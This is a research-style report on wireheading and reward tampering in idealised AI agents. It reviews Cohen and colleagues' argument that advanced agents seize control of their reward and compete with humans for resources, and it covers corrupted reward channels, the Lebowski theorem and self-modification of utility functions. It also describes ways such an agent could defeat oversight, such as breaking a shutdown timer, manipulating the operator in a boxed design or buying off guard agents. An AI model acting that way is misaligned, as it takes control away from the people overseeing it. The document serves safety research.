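One response is to redesign the agent as part of the world it models. The most obvious way is to use one universal distribution to predict both the agent's actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI and prove that it can fail to learn even an environment in which the reward equals the agent's last action. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, so they leave open whether joint AIXI would fail if it chose its own actions. They prefer reflective AIXI, which uses an oracle that lets the agent's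 hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. They think its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. They are less convinced by the most extreme version of Orseau and Ring's 2012 model, in which the agent is a collection of bits on the environment's tape, because that version makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

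### Death as missing probability

AIXI already has something like Xia's halting programs. In equation 2, the probabilities $\rho(o \mid ha)$ may add up to less than 1, because some programs that fit the history so far may never output another observation. No algorithm can remove all such programs in advance, since this would require solving the halting problem. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the shortfall

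$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)$$

is the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die if it takes action $a$. Without another observation, the agent has no new history to act on.

They prove that an agent with such a shortfall behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. The reward is 0 because a future without observations adds nothing to the sum, not because the agent's design specifies that value.

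Adding the same amount to every other reward can change what the agent does, because the reward for death stays at 0. Normally, adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference to an agent's choices. Suppose an informed chess agent will draw all ten of its remaining games, but could instead choose an action that is certain to kill it at once.

| Reward scheme | Ten draws | Ten games with a delusion box | Immediate death |
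|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1, draw 0.4, loss 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Every reward lowered by 1.1 | −7 | −1 | 0 |

Under both schemes the agent prefers wins to draws and draws to losses, but it avoids death under the first and chooses it under the second. Martin and colleagues prove both results for informed agents in general, with non-negative rewards in the first case and negative rewards in the second. The delusion box column, which is not part of their argument, bears on Statement 6. If even the highest reward is below 0, an agent with a delusion box still prefers to die. The reward-maximising agent resembles a survival agent only because its rewards run from 0 to 1, which makes the simpleton's reward of 0 the worst possible.

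Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition for shutting it down. They call the proposal tentative. A suicidal agent would itself be a risk, and its designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

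Their results for learning agents partly support Bensinger. They show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually follows, goes to 0 over time, however dangerous the environment is. Suppose AIXI starts by giving equal weight to a risky environment, which has a 10% chance of killing it at each step, and a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about 1 to 194. In the risky environment, AIXI has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving that long, but if it does, it will be nearly sure that it is safe. It can't correct this belief, because only its own death would show that the belief was wrong.

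Martin and colleagues note that although AIXI learns that it will live forever, it doesn't necessarily learn that it can't die. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience gives it no reason to drop the hypothesis that jumping is fatal.

The same selection effect should apply to Ring and Orseau's learning agents if their replacement is permanent, because the original program only acts on histories in which it is still installed. A reward-maximising agent that had survived many real dangers could come to believe it was safe and stop defending itself. This is another reason to doubt that it would end up behaving like the informed survival agent.

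### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability is related to death, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may just be a poor predictor that makes no further predictions, in which case the missing probability measures what the agent doesn't know.

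Their example has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with a probability of 1/2, before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has the weight $2^{-t}$. If ending means death, then always taking action 1 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1$$

and always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}$$

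because the agent has only a $2^{-t}$ chance of receiving the reward at step $t$. It should therefore take action 1.

If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent must consider every way the history might continue after the prediction runs out. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule that assumes the worst of these continuations. The worst possible reward here is 1, so the agent counts on at least 1 at every step. They note that this gives action 2 a higher value than the death reading does. That value comes to 4/3. Another option is to ignore programs that stop and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The agent then expects a reward of 2 at every step.

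| Meaning of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Nothing, after rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The agent takes action 1 under the death reading and action 2 under either of the others. The death and pessimistic ignorance readings would lead to the same action if the lowest possible reward were 0, because the worst continuation would then give a reward of 0, just as death does. AIXI's rewards usually have this minimum, so in practice the two readings often lead to the same behaviour.

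Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest that a better-founded way of rescaling might be preferable. With their framework, designers can also keep the death interpretation and choose the utility of every history that ends early. They then set the value of dying explicitly, rather than letting it depend on where the reward scale has its zero.

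## Reward as evidence of the intended objective

A reward-maximising agent's objective does not change when it uses the delusion box and stops trying to win at chess. Its utility function is $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, the latest reward, both before and after it discovers the box, so winning at chess was never its objective.

### Whose objective it was

The intended objective existed in the designer's mind, and the agent served it only because winning was the best way to get reward as long as the judge's verdicts reached the agent unaltered. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) write in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that a designer who constructs a reward signal and an algorithm that maximises it must also ensure that solving the task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. An agent that can take control of its reward breaks this last condition, although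 its algorithm still works perfectly, and they call hijacking the reward "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

They relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Here the regularity is that the agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when it has won. Similarly, a salesperson on commission may never have cared about selling, but the employer finds this out only once the salesperson can edit the sales records.

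A clever chess agent could describe exactly what its designer wanted and still send the overwriting program. Its understanding of the designer's wishes is part of its model of the world, but equation 3 adds up only rewards. The LessWrong post *The Lebowski Theorem*, which sets out a debate about wireheading, attributes to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro the argument that a chess machine would consider editing its count of games won, compare the idea with its own understanding of winning, and reject it. The post's imagined opponent asks why the machine would care. Omohundro's argument needs a utility function that refers to chess itself, which the reward-maximising agent doesn't have.

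A designer who sends a reward of 1 is telling the agent that something about the world is satisfactory. One hope is that an agent would treat rewards as messages, try to find out what they were about, and pursue that. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent would still tamper with its reward, because it can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

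### Two explanations of the same rewards

Their main example is a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. The number is always accurate, which sets aside the problem of mistaken evaluations. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody tells the agent about this arrangement, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

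In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses that the agent should consider. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees.

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
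|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Better day | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Paper showing "1" in front of the camera | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary experience can't separate the hypotheses, because the camera sees whatever the box displays and both hypotheses predict the reward correctly, however much data the agent collects. To test them, the agent has to make the number the camera sees differ from the number on the box. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, suggests putting a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. The result contradicts the distal hypothesis and shows the agent that it can get a reward of 1 whenever it likes.

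The reward might also equal a number further along the same chain, such as the one in the wire behind the camera or the one in a memory cell. An experiment can rule out an early link by changing a later one, as the paper does, but nothing can rule out the last link, because the agent would have to receive a reward different from the one it receives. Cohen and colleagues therefore say that no observation can refute the conclusion that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers.

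However, the experiment doesn't show what the designers meant. A third hypothesis, that the designers care about the number on the box and the paper corrupted the reading, also fits every row of the table. It too predicts a reward of 1 from the paper, so an agent that maximises the reward it receives will use the paper whichever of the two hypotheses that fit the table is true. The difference would matter only to an agent whose utility depended on something other than the reward received.

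### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues derive their conclusion from six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. People can think of the proximal hypothesis, so the agent will think of it too.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning.
3. The agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis. In other words, it doesn't consider the distal hypothesis vastly more plausible before seeing any evidence that separates them.
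4. An experiment to separate the hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably accomplish it. The achievement that matters here is gaining enough power to secure the reward for good.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. The game here is a contest with humans over energy and other resources.

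The first four imply that the agent will run the experiment and then control its reward. The last two imply that humans won't be able to stop it.

The second, third and fourth depend on one another, as the earlier threshold for an agent that can try the box once shows. (The calculation is an illustration, not part of the paper.) With the same values of $\bar r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the experiment is worthwhile if the proximal hypothesis has a probability above $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of steps that count. If that hypothesis takes $b$ more bits to describe than the distal one, the odds against it are $2^b$ to 1, and the condition becomes

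$$n > 2^b$$

With 10 extra bits, the agent runs the experiment if it cares about more than 1,024 steps. With 30 extra bits, it has to care about more than a billion. Cohen gives a similar example, in which an agent shouldn't test two hypotheses because it thinks one is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

Cohen acknowledges that the third assumption would fail for an agent that has only seen chess positions. "Reward comes from winning" is a far shorter description than one that includes Earth and a computer on it that simulates a chess game and registers the result. Such an agent would take the distal hypothesis for granted. (Ring and Orseau's agent differs because they assume it already suspects that it has a delusion box.) An agent that does useful work in the world has to model computers, cameras and people anyway, so the proximal hypothesis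 needs few extra bits.

An interviewer asked whether designers could create the missing bias by holding up pieces of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button. The agent could then suppose that reward equals what the camera sees except when someone presses the button, which again fits all the data. This hypothesis is slightly longer, and Cohen didn't rule out that enough such complications would make the agent ignore it. In the calculation above, each bit added to the hypothesis doubles the horizon at which the experiment becomes worthwhile, so the method looks more promising for agents that don't plan very far ahead.

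### Whether the agent would pursue reward at all

The best-known objection, from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that training uses reward to select some behaviours over others, but the resulting agent need not want reward or even have a concept of it. An interviewer compared this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter does a trick best. The puppies may inherit the trick without ever having worked for a treat.

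Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do very well only if it uses the score in the first few attempts to work out what counts as success and then pursues it. Whether or not anyone calls the score "reward", the agent treats an observation as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He made the same point about a chatbot that learns what its user wants from remarks such as "perfect, that's great", and could try to control what its microphone picks up.

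This is a good reply for agents that must keep learning their goal as they act. It is weaker for a system that stops receiving reward after training, although Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings. It also doesn't show that an agent that uses the score as evidence will value the score. A person can know that a drug would feel better than anything else in life and still refuse it. Cohen addresses this with an argument from selection. He thinks an agent is unlikely to be much better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it, unless its task is narrow.

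The interviewers raised human evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people set out to do so as often as possible. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live. It has had no time, for example, to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and adjust the agent before the agent encountered one. This would select for reward much more strongly, but it would favour tampering only if the algorithm counted tampered reward in the simulated cases as a success. A developer who noticed such a case could score it as a failure.

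### What no agent can learn from corrupt reward

An agent that sincerely wanted to serve the intended objective would also have difficulty learning it from reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give this problem a formal model. Each state $s$ of the environment has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designers want. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

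$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The true reward differs from what this report calls the inner reward, because a mistaken judge gives an inner reward that is already corrupt. The model therefore covers badly chosen rewards as well as tampering.

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, $C_s$ maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1. Wherever the sensor works normally, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. The robot sees its state and the observed reward, but never the true reward.

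Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. They prove in their No Free Lunch theorem that if the true reward function and the corruption function could each be any function, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world in which good and bad change places:

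$$\dot R^-(s) = 1-\dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The two reversals cancel, so $C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, and both worlds produce the same observations. Suppose the robot can bake cakes or stand in the shower, with the following rewards per hour.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in the first world | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
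| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror world the designers want the robot in the shower, and the cake reward is the corrupt one. A robot that bakes for ten hours collects a true reward of 8 in the first world. In the mirror world it collects only 2 when it could have had 10, so its regret there is 8. A robot that spends all ten hours in the shower has a regret of 8 in the first world. Dividing the time equally is the best compromise, with a regret of 4 in both worlds.

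The general argument works the same way. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest total true reward that any agent could collect in the first world over $t$ steps. An agent that collects $G$ there collects $t-G$ in the mirror world, where the most it could have had is $t-m$. Its regrets are therefore

$$M-G \quad\text{and}\quad (t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$$

These add up to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The theorem follows by choosing the pair of worlds for which $M-m$, the worst possible regret, is largest.

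Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since observed reward carries no information about true reward if every form of corruption is possible. The theorem shows that some further assumption is needed to connect the two. Modest assumptions may not be enough. They also consider environments in which only a limited number of states are corrupt, many states are good, and the agent can never get trapped. Even there, a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption can have nearly the maximum regret.

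The agent can escape the problem if it can learn about a state while in a different one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns what the shower is worth only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the robot can also learn this elsewhere. For example, a supervisor in the laboratory might watch a recording of the robot in the shower and later tell it that being there was worthless. If the robot knows that rewards and reports in the laboratory are reliable, it can rule out the mirror world.

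The paper compares several sources of information about the intended objective and concludes that the safest are stories, from which an agent can learn human values, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets an evaluation for only some of the states. An agent that infers what people want from their behaviour can still misread them, for instance by taking a supervisor's action in some state as a wish to stay there.

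Their second approach is to make the agent optimise less. Suppose 50 states show a high reward and one of them is corrupt. An agent that picks one of the 50 at random has a 2% chance of choosing the corrupt state, whereas a maximiser will choose it if it shows the highest reward. This method, called quantilisation, helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

Both approaches work only if there are some things the agent can't corrupt. The supervisor's report helps only if the robot can't falsify it, and an agent powerful enough to satisfy Cohen and colleagues' last two assumptions might also be able to corrupt the laboratory.

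### Whether an agent in control of its reward would be passive

The rats that controlled their own electrodes mainly endangered themselves. *What is wireheading*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that wireheading could be benign if the AI stopped doing anything, but a problem if a powerful AI acted to prevent anyone from ending its wireheading.

The argument for passivity is that an agent with the maximum reward has nothing more to gain. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made a version of this argument in a tweet that was circulating by April 2018, writing that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek and interprets it as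 an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. It also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine first considers whether it would be easier to do its task or to get out of it.

*The Lebowski Theorem* develops the tweet into an argument. For any plan that destroys humanity on the way to some goal, the AI could find a quicker and safer trick, such as feeding false images to its cameras or bribing someone to change its code. The AI would therefore wirehead first and do no great harm.

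This works only if the agent counts effort against a plan. One commenter on the post asks whether it assumes a lazy AI. People dislike effort, but equation 3 has no term for it, so Ring and Orseau's agent rates an easy plan and a hard one equally if they have the same expected reward.

The argument also assumes that an agent has nothing more to do once it has hacked its reward. In the interview, Cohen was asked why an agent wouldn't just rewrite a line of its own code, which seems much easier than taking over the world. He answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the agent would expect only a short period of high reward. Erasing its expectation of a shutdown wouldn't solve this, because the agent judges every plan by what it predicts now. It would predict that a shutdown would end the reward whether or not it still expected one.

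The argument that such an agent is dangerous starts from this need to keep the reward. Even when its camera sees a 1, the agent can still make the camera more likely to keep seeing a 1. In their article in The Conversation, the researchers list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera, and argue that more energy would always reduce the risk further. Humans would then have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as an "ever-more-secure fortress" around the agent's sensors. Ring and Orseau identify a similar motive by comparing a reward-maximising agent with a survival agent.

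Goals that have nothing to do with reward can cause the same problem. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, it can keep checking, because becoming slightly more certain is worth more to it than stopping. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an AI that only wants a particular car to be red and builds defences so that nobody can ever repaint it.

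### What decides between the two

A simple model, which does not come from these sources, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the agent already receives a reward of 1 at every step, but each step carries a probability $\lambda$ that something will end the reward for good. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$, which gives the agent an effective horizon of $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. It can do nothing, or it can try to remove the danger at once. The attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and failure costs the agent all its reward. The values are

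$$v(\text{passive}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-\lambda)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\lambda)}, \qquad v(\text{act}) = \frac{s}{1-\gamma}$$

so the agent acts if

$$s > \frac{1}{1+\lambda(N-1)}$$

| Effective horizon $N$ | Chance of success needed if $\lambda$ is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of success needed if $\lambda$ is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.991 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.999 |
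| 1,000,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.50 |

An agent with a short horizon does not act against the danger unless it is almost certain to succeed. Heavier discounting has the same effect because it shortens the horizon. An agent that cares about a million steps and faces the larger risk would act even if its chance of success were only slightly above one in a thousand.

The term $s$ reflects the agent's power. If success is certain, any risk above zero makes the agent act, as long as it cares about more than one step. Cohen's example is an agent that can reduce its risk of losing the maximum reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. An agent that ignored differences this small would have no reason to act, but under equations 1 to 3 the agent takes every difference into account.

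A weak agent would behave well for a different reason. Cohen doubts that moderately advanced agents would tamper harmfully, because people would switch them off if they did anything that looked bad. Their good behaviour, like that of the agent in Aslanides's maze, would be weak evidence of what they would do with more power.

People can also affect the calculation by making the passive option more secure. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give a reward-seeking AI almost everything it wants as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for doing its task well. If they promise it 99% of the value of the best reward they could cheaply provide, it gains from a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep their promise. If it is 95% confident, it would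 need a chance of success above about 94%.

According to the proposal, an AI might try less hard once satisfied, it might have other, more ambitious goals, and satisfying AIs stops being a solution once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. The model gives the same result for very powerful AIs, since an agent sure of winning would not need to rely on anyone's promise. The Lebowski argument is therefore most plausible for agents that care mainly about the near future or have little chance of defeating the people around them. It is least plausible for the superintelligent AI in Bach's tweet, unless that AI cares mainly about the near future.

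### Short horizons and guards

Cohen accepts that the 2022 paper's argument does not apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent. An experiment with a piece of paper takes up a larger share of the time such an agent cares about, so the fourth assumption fails, and the agent would have little time to gain power. He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards for the next hour. But he worries about how far designers might extend the horizon, and he points out that if a timer decides when the agent's hour is over, the agent may gain by breaking the timer. It would then need only enough time to do that, rather than enough to take over the world.

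The 2019 design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter combines a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, and it can't affect the outside world until that reward has been given, so power outside the room is useless to it. It can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because the short horizon limits only which future rewards it pursues.

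They prove that the agent would eventually collect reward at least as well as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. But like AIXI, the agent would need far too much computing power to be built. The design also doesn't stop the agent from manipulating the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because the damage would be limited to the operator's brain.

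The interviewers also asked whether several advanced agents might keep one another in check. Cohen replied that guards that also maximise reward would have no reason to refuse if a more capable agent offered to secure the maximum reward for all of them. This argument depends on the guards trusting the offer. A guard already receiving a high reward from its operators would have to compare the operators' promise with that of an agent trying to escape the operators' control. Giving two agents opposite aims would not reassure Cohen either, because the balance would fail as soon as one gained an advantage.

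## Valuing the modelled world instead of the observations

Short horizons and guards restrain an agent that still maximises reward. Another approach is to build an agent whose goal is about the world itself, so that it gains nothing from faking its observations.

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey argued for giving an agent a utility function instead of a reward signal. The function is a built-in rule that the agent uses to score each future it could bring about. The agent uses its present rule even to score futures in which someone replaces that rule.

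Dewey's rule takes the agent's history as its input, and Everitt and colleagues note that he called the design "observation-utility maximization". This design gives the agent no reason to change the rule, but it doesn't necessarily protect the rule's input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also applied its own rule, and it faked a checkmate because the rule depended only on observations. To prevent this, the rule has to evaluate the board itself instead of the agent's observations of it.

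Everitt and Hutter compare the two kinds of agent in a simple setting with one action and one reward. The action $a$ leads to a state of the world $s$ with probability $B(s \mid a)$, and the agent then receives a reward $r$ with probability $B(r \mid s)$. A reward-maximising agent and an agent with a utility function $u$ on states value the action as

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r, \qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

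The reward does not appear in the second formula. Suppose the chess agent can either play on, with a 0.4 chance of winning, or abandon the game and rewire its sensor to show a reward of 1. The reward-maximising agent values these options at 0.4 and 1, so it rewires the sensor. If $u$ is 1 for a won position and 0 for any other, the utility agent values them at 0.4 and 0, so it keeps playing.

### The experience machine

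The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a similar choice in 1974. He imagined an experience machine that would give a person the most pleasant experiences possible, although none of the events in them would really happen. If pleasure were all that mattered, everybody should plug in. Nozick thought life in the machine would be worse than real life, so he concluded that other things must matter too. Everitt and Hutter observe that a reward-maximising agent would enter the machine and a utility agent would not.

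*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that a utilitarian who counts only pleasure has no grounds for objecting to a delusion box, because the reasoning that permits the experience machine also permits the box. The paper adds that the agent may not find the "true" environment rewarding. This is a fair point, since only the designer has grounds to object to the box.

The two thought experiments also differ in purpose. Nozick was testing a theory of what is good for people, and someone who would plug in may disagree with him. An agent's designer only needs to find a utility function that gives plugging in a low score, which doesn't require settling that dispute.

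### Hibbard's proposal

No agent has direct access to the state of the world, so a practical utility function has to work from the agent's estimate of it. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he couldn't see as he wrote but believed were resting in the kitchen and judged to be reasonably happy. He had inferred this from past observations, but he was evaluating his mental model of the house. He adds that a film doesn't mislead him as a delusion would, because he uses what he sees on the screen to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

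A model-based utility function works in two steps. First, the agent finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history, weighing how well each program fits against how simple it is:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

AIXI keeps every program that fits, whereas this agent commits to one, which may include random choices. Second, the agent calculates utility from the program's internal states. Several sequences of states $\sigma$ may be compatible with the same history, so it takes the average:

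$$u(h) = \sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,\sigma)$$

The result is still a function of the history, so the agent can plan with equations 1 to 3 as before, but the history now has to include the agent's actions. The agent can then tell a faked checkmate from a real one, because its actions show that it produced the picture itself.

### An agent that has to keep looking

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three true-or-false variables. Call them $x$, $y$ and $z$. At each step they change as follows:

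$$\begin{aligned} x_t &= y_{t-1} \text{ xor } z_{t-1} \quad\text{with probability 0.99, otherwise the opposite}\\ y_t &= x_{t-1}\\ z_t &= y_{t-1} \end{aligned}$$

"Xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent normally sees $x$ and $z$ but never $y$. It has a switch that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses, which makes the switch a small delusion box. At each step the agent guesses the value of $y$, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions don't affect the three variables.

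The agent first spends a training period learning these rules. When the switch is off, its observations usually run through a cycle of seven patterns. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to produce this cycle by themselves, so the agent can infer a third. If it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so something outside the agent's observations must have continued the cycle. Hibbard wrote a short program to try all 1,458 combinations of starting values and rules of the simplest workable form, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence.

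Once the agent knows the rules, it can work out the variable it can't see. Since $y_t = x_{t-1}$, an agent that saw $x$ at the last step knows $y$ now. If it overwrites its observations, it has to predict $x$ from older values, and each prediction adds another 1% chance of an irregular transition. Hibbard's argument doesn't use the following figures, which come from applying the rules above.

| Steps since the agent last saw the real values | Chance that its best guess is right |
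|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.50 |

The agent's expected utility equals its chance of guessing right. An agent that always leaves the switch off expects a utility of 1 per step, while one that leaves it on permanently ends up guessing at random. The agent could make its sensors show any values, but this would not help it guess $y$, because its model includes the switch. The agent therefore leaves the switch off.

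In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can observe. The variable takes a random value every fourth step and keeps it until the next draw. An agent that observes the variable is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its expected utility is 0.875. If it overwrote its observations, its expected utility would be 0.5. An agent whose utility depended on matching its observation could score 1 at every step by always guessing "true" and overwriting its observation with "true". The model-based agent doesn't do this because its utility depends on the variable in the environment.

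### Limits of the examples

These agents value accurate observations only as a means to better guesses. In the first example, overwriting the observations for a single step lowers expected utility by 0.01. If the effort of observing lowered utility by more than that, the agent would sometimes choose not to observe.

Hibbard acknowledges that the motive to keep looking disappears in a deterministic environment that the agent has fully learned. If the regular transition always held, every chance in the table would be 1, and the agent would gain nothing from further observations. It would have no reason to use the switch either, and if it did, it would still guess $y$ correctly. Self-delusion would therefore be harmless here, but an agent in the physical world could never be so sure of its model.

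Hibbard also demonstrates the idea only by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. He argues that the examples show a general reason not to self-delude, because an agent has to sharpen its estimates to raise its utility. But this reason applies only when better estimates help the agent to act. If the chess agent had probably won a game and could do nothing more about it, checking the result would not change its expected utility, since the average over what it might find equals its present estimate.

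The designer also has to describe the target before the agent has a model. In the first example, Hibbard describes it as the environment variable that doesn't appear in the agent's observations. This works because exactly one variable in the learned model fits the description. If none fitted, or several did, the agent would have no usable goal. Hibbard concludes that the method can't work in an environment the designer knows nothing about, but expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

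### Whether the agent would rewrite its utility function

An agent that can't gain by faking its observations might still gain by adopting an easier goal. The chess agent could replace its utility function with one that gives every position a utility of 1.

Hibbard argues that it would not. He considers an agent whose every decision consists of an action and a policy, which is the rule that will make its next decision. If a policy $\pi$ responds to the history $h$ with the action $a'$ and the successor $\pi'$, its value is

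$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi',ha')$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The same $u$ applies at every later step, so the agent judges its successors by its present utility function. Its original policy already picks the action and successor with the highest value by that standard after every history. No replacement can do better, and Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He also assumes that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.

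In a 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard applies the same reasoning to himself. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that the drug would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and relationships, which he values now.

The argument depends on the designer correctly choosing which utility the agent maximises. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines that the agent's utility function is shown on a screen and may change from one step to the next. Heinisch tentatively favours an agent that maximises utility at each future step as measured by the function on the screen at that step. But a reader points out that such an agent would try to get easy utility functions onto the screen. Heinisch agrees that the agent could accept the simpleton gambit, giving up its ability to act in exchange for the highest utility from then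 on.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, identify what decides the matter. They define three value functions, which are ways for an agent to add up the utility of its possible futures:

- A hedonistic value function judges each future step by the utility function the agent will have at that step.
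- An ignorant value function judges every future step by the agent's present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic value function also uses the present utility function, and predicts each action from the policy the agent will really have by then.

Their example is a chess agent that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. To put numbers on this, suppose the agent expects to draw its next three games, for a utility of 0.4 each. If it typed the command, it would stop caring about the results and lose all three. Leaving out discounting, the values are

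| Value function | Keep the utility function | Rewrite it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.2 | 3 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 1.2 | 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 1.2 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove these results in general. A hedonistic agent can't do better than to give itself a utility of 1 in every situation. It may then act only to survive and keep receiving that utility, or it may be indifferent to being switched off. An ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself, but none to avoid doing so, so it might damage its own circuits by accident. Ignorant agents typically come from designs that, like AIXI, assume that actions can never affect the agent itself.

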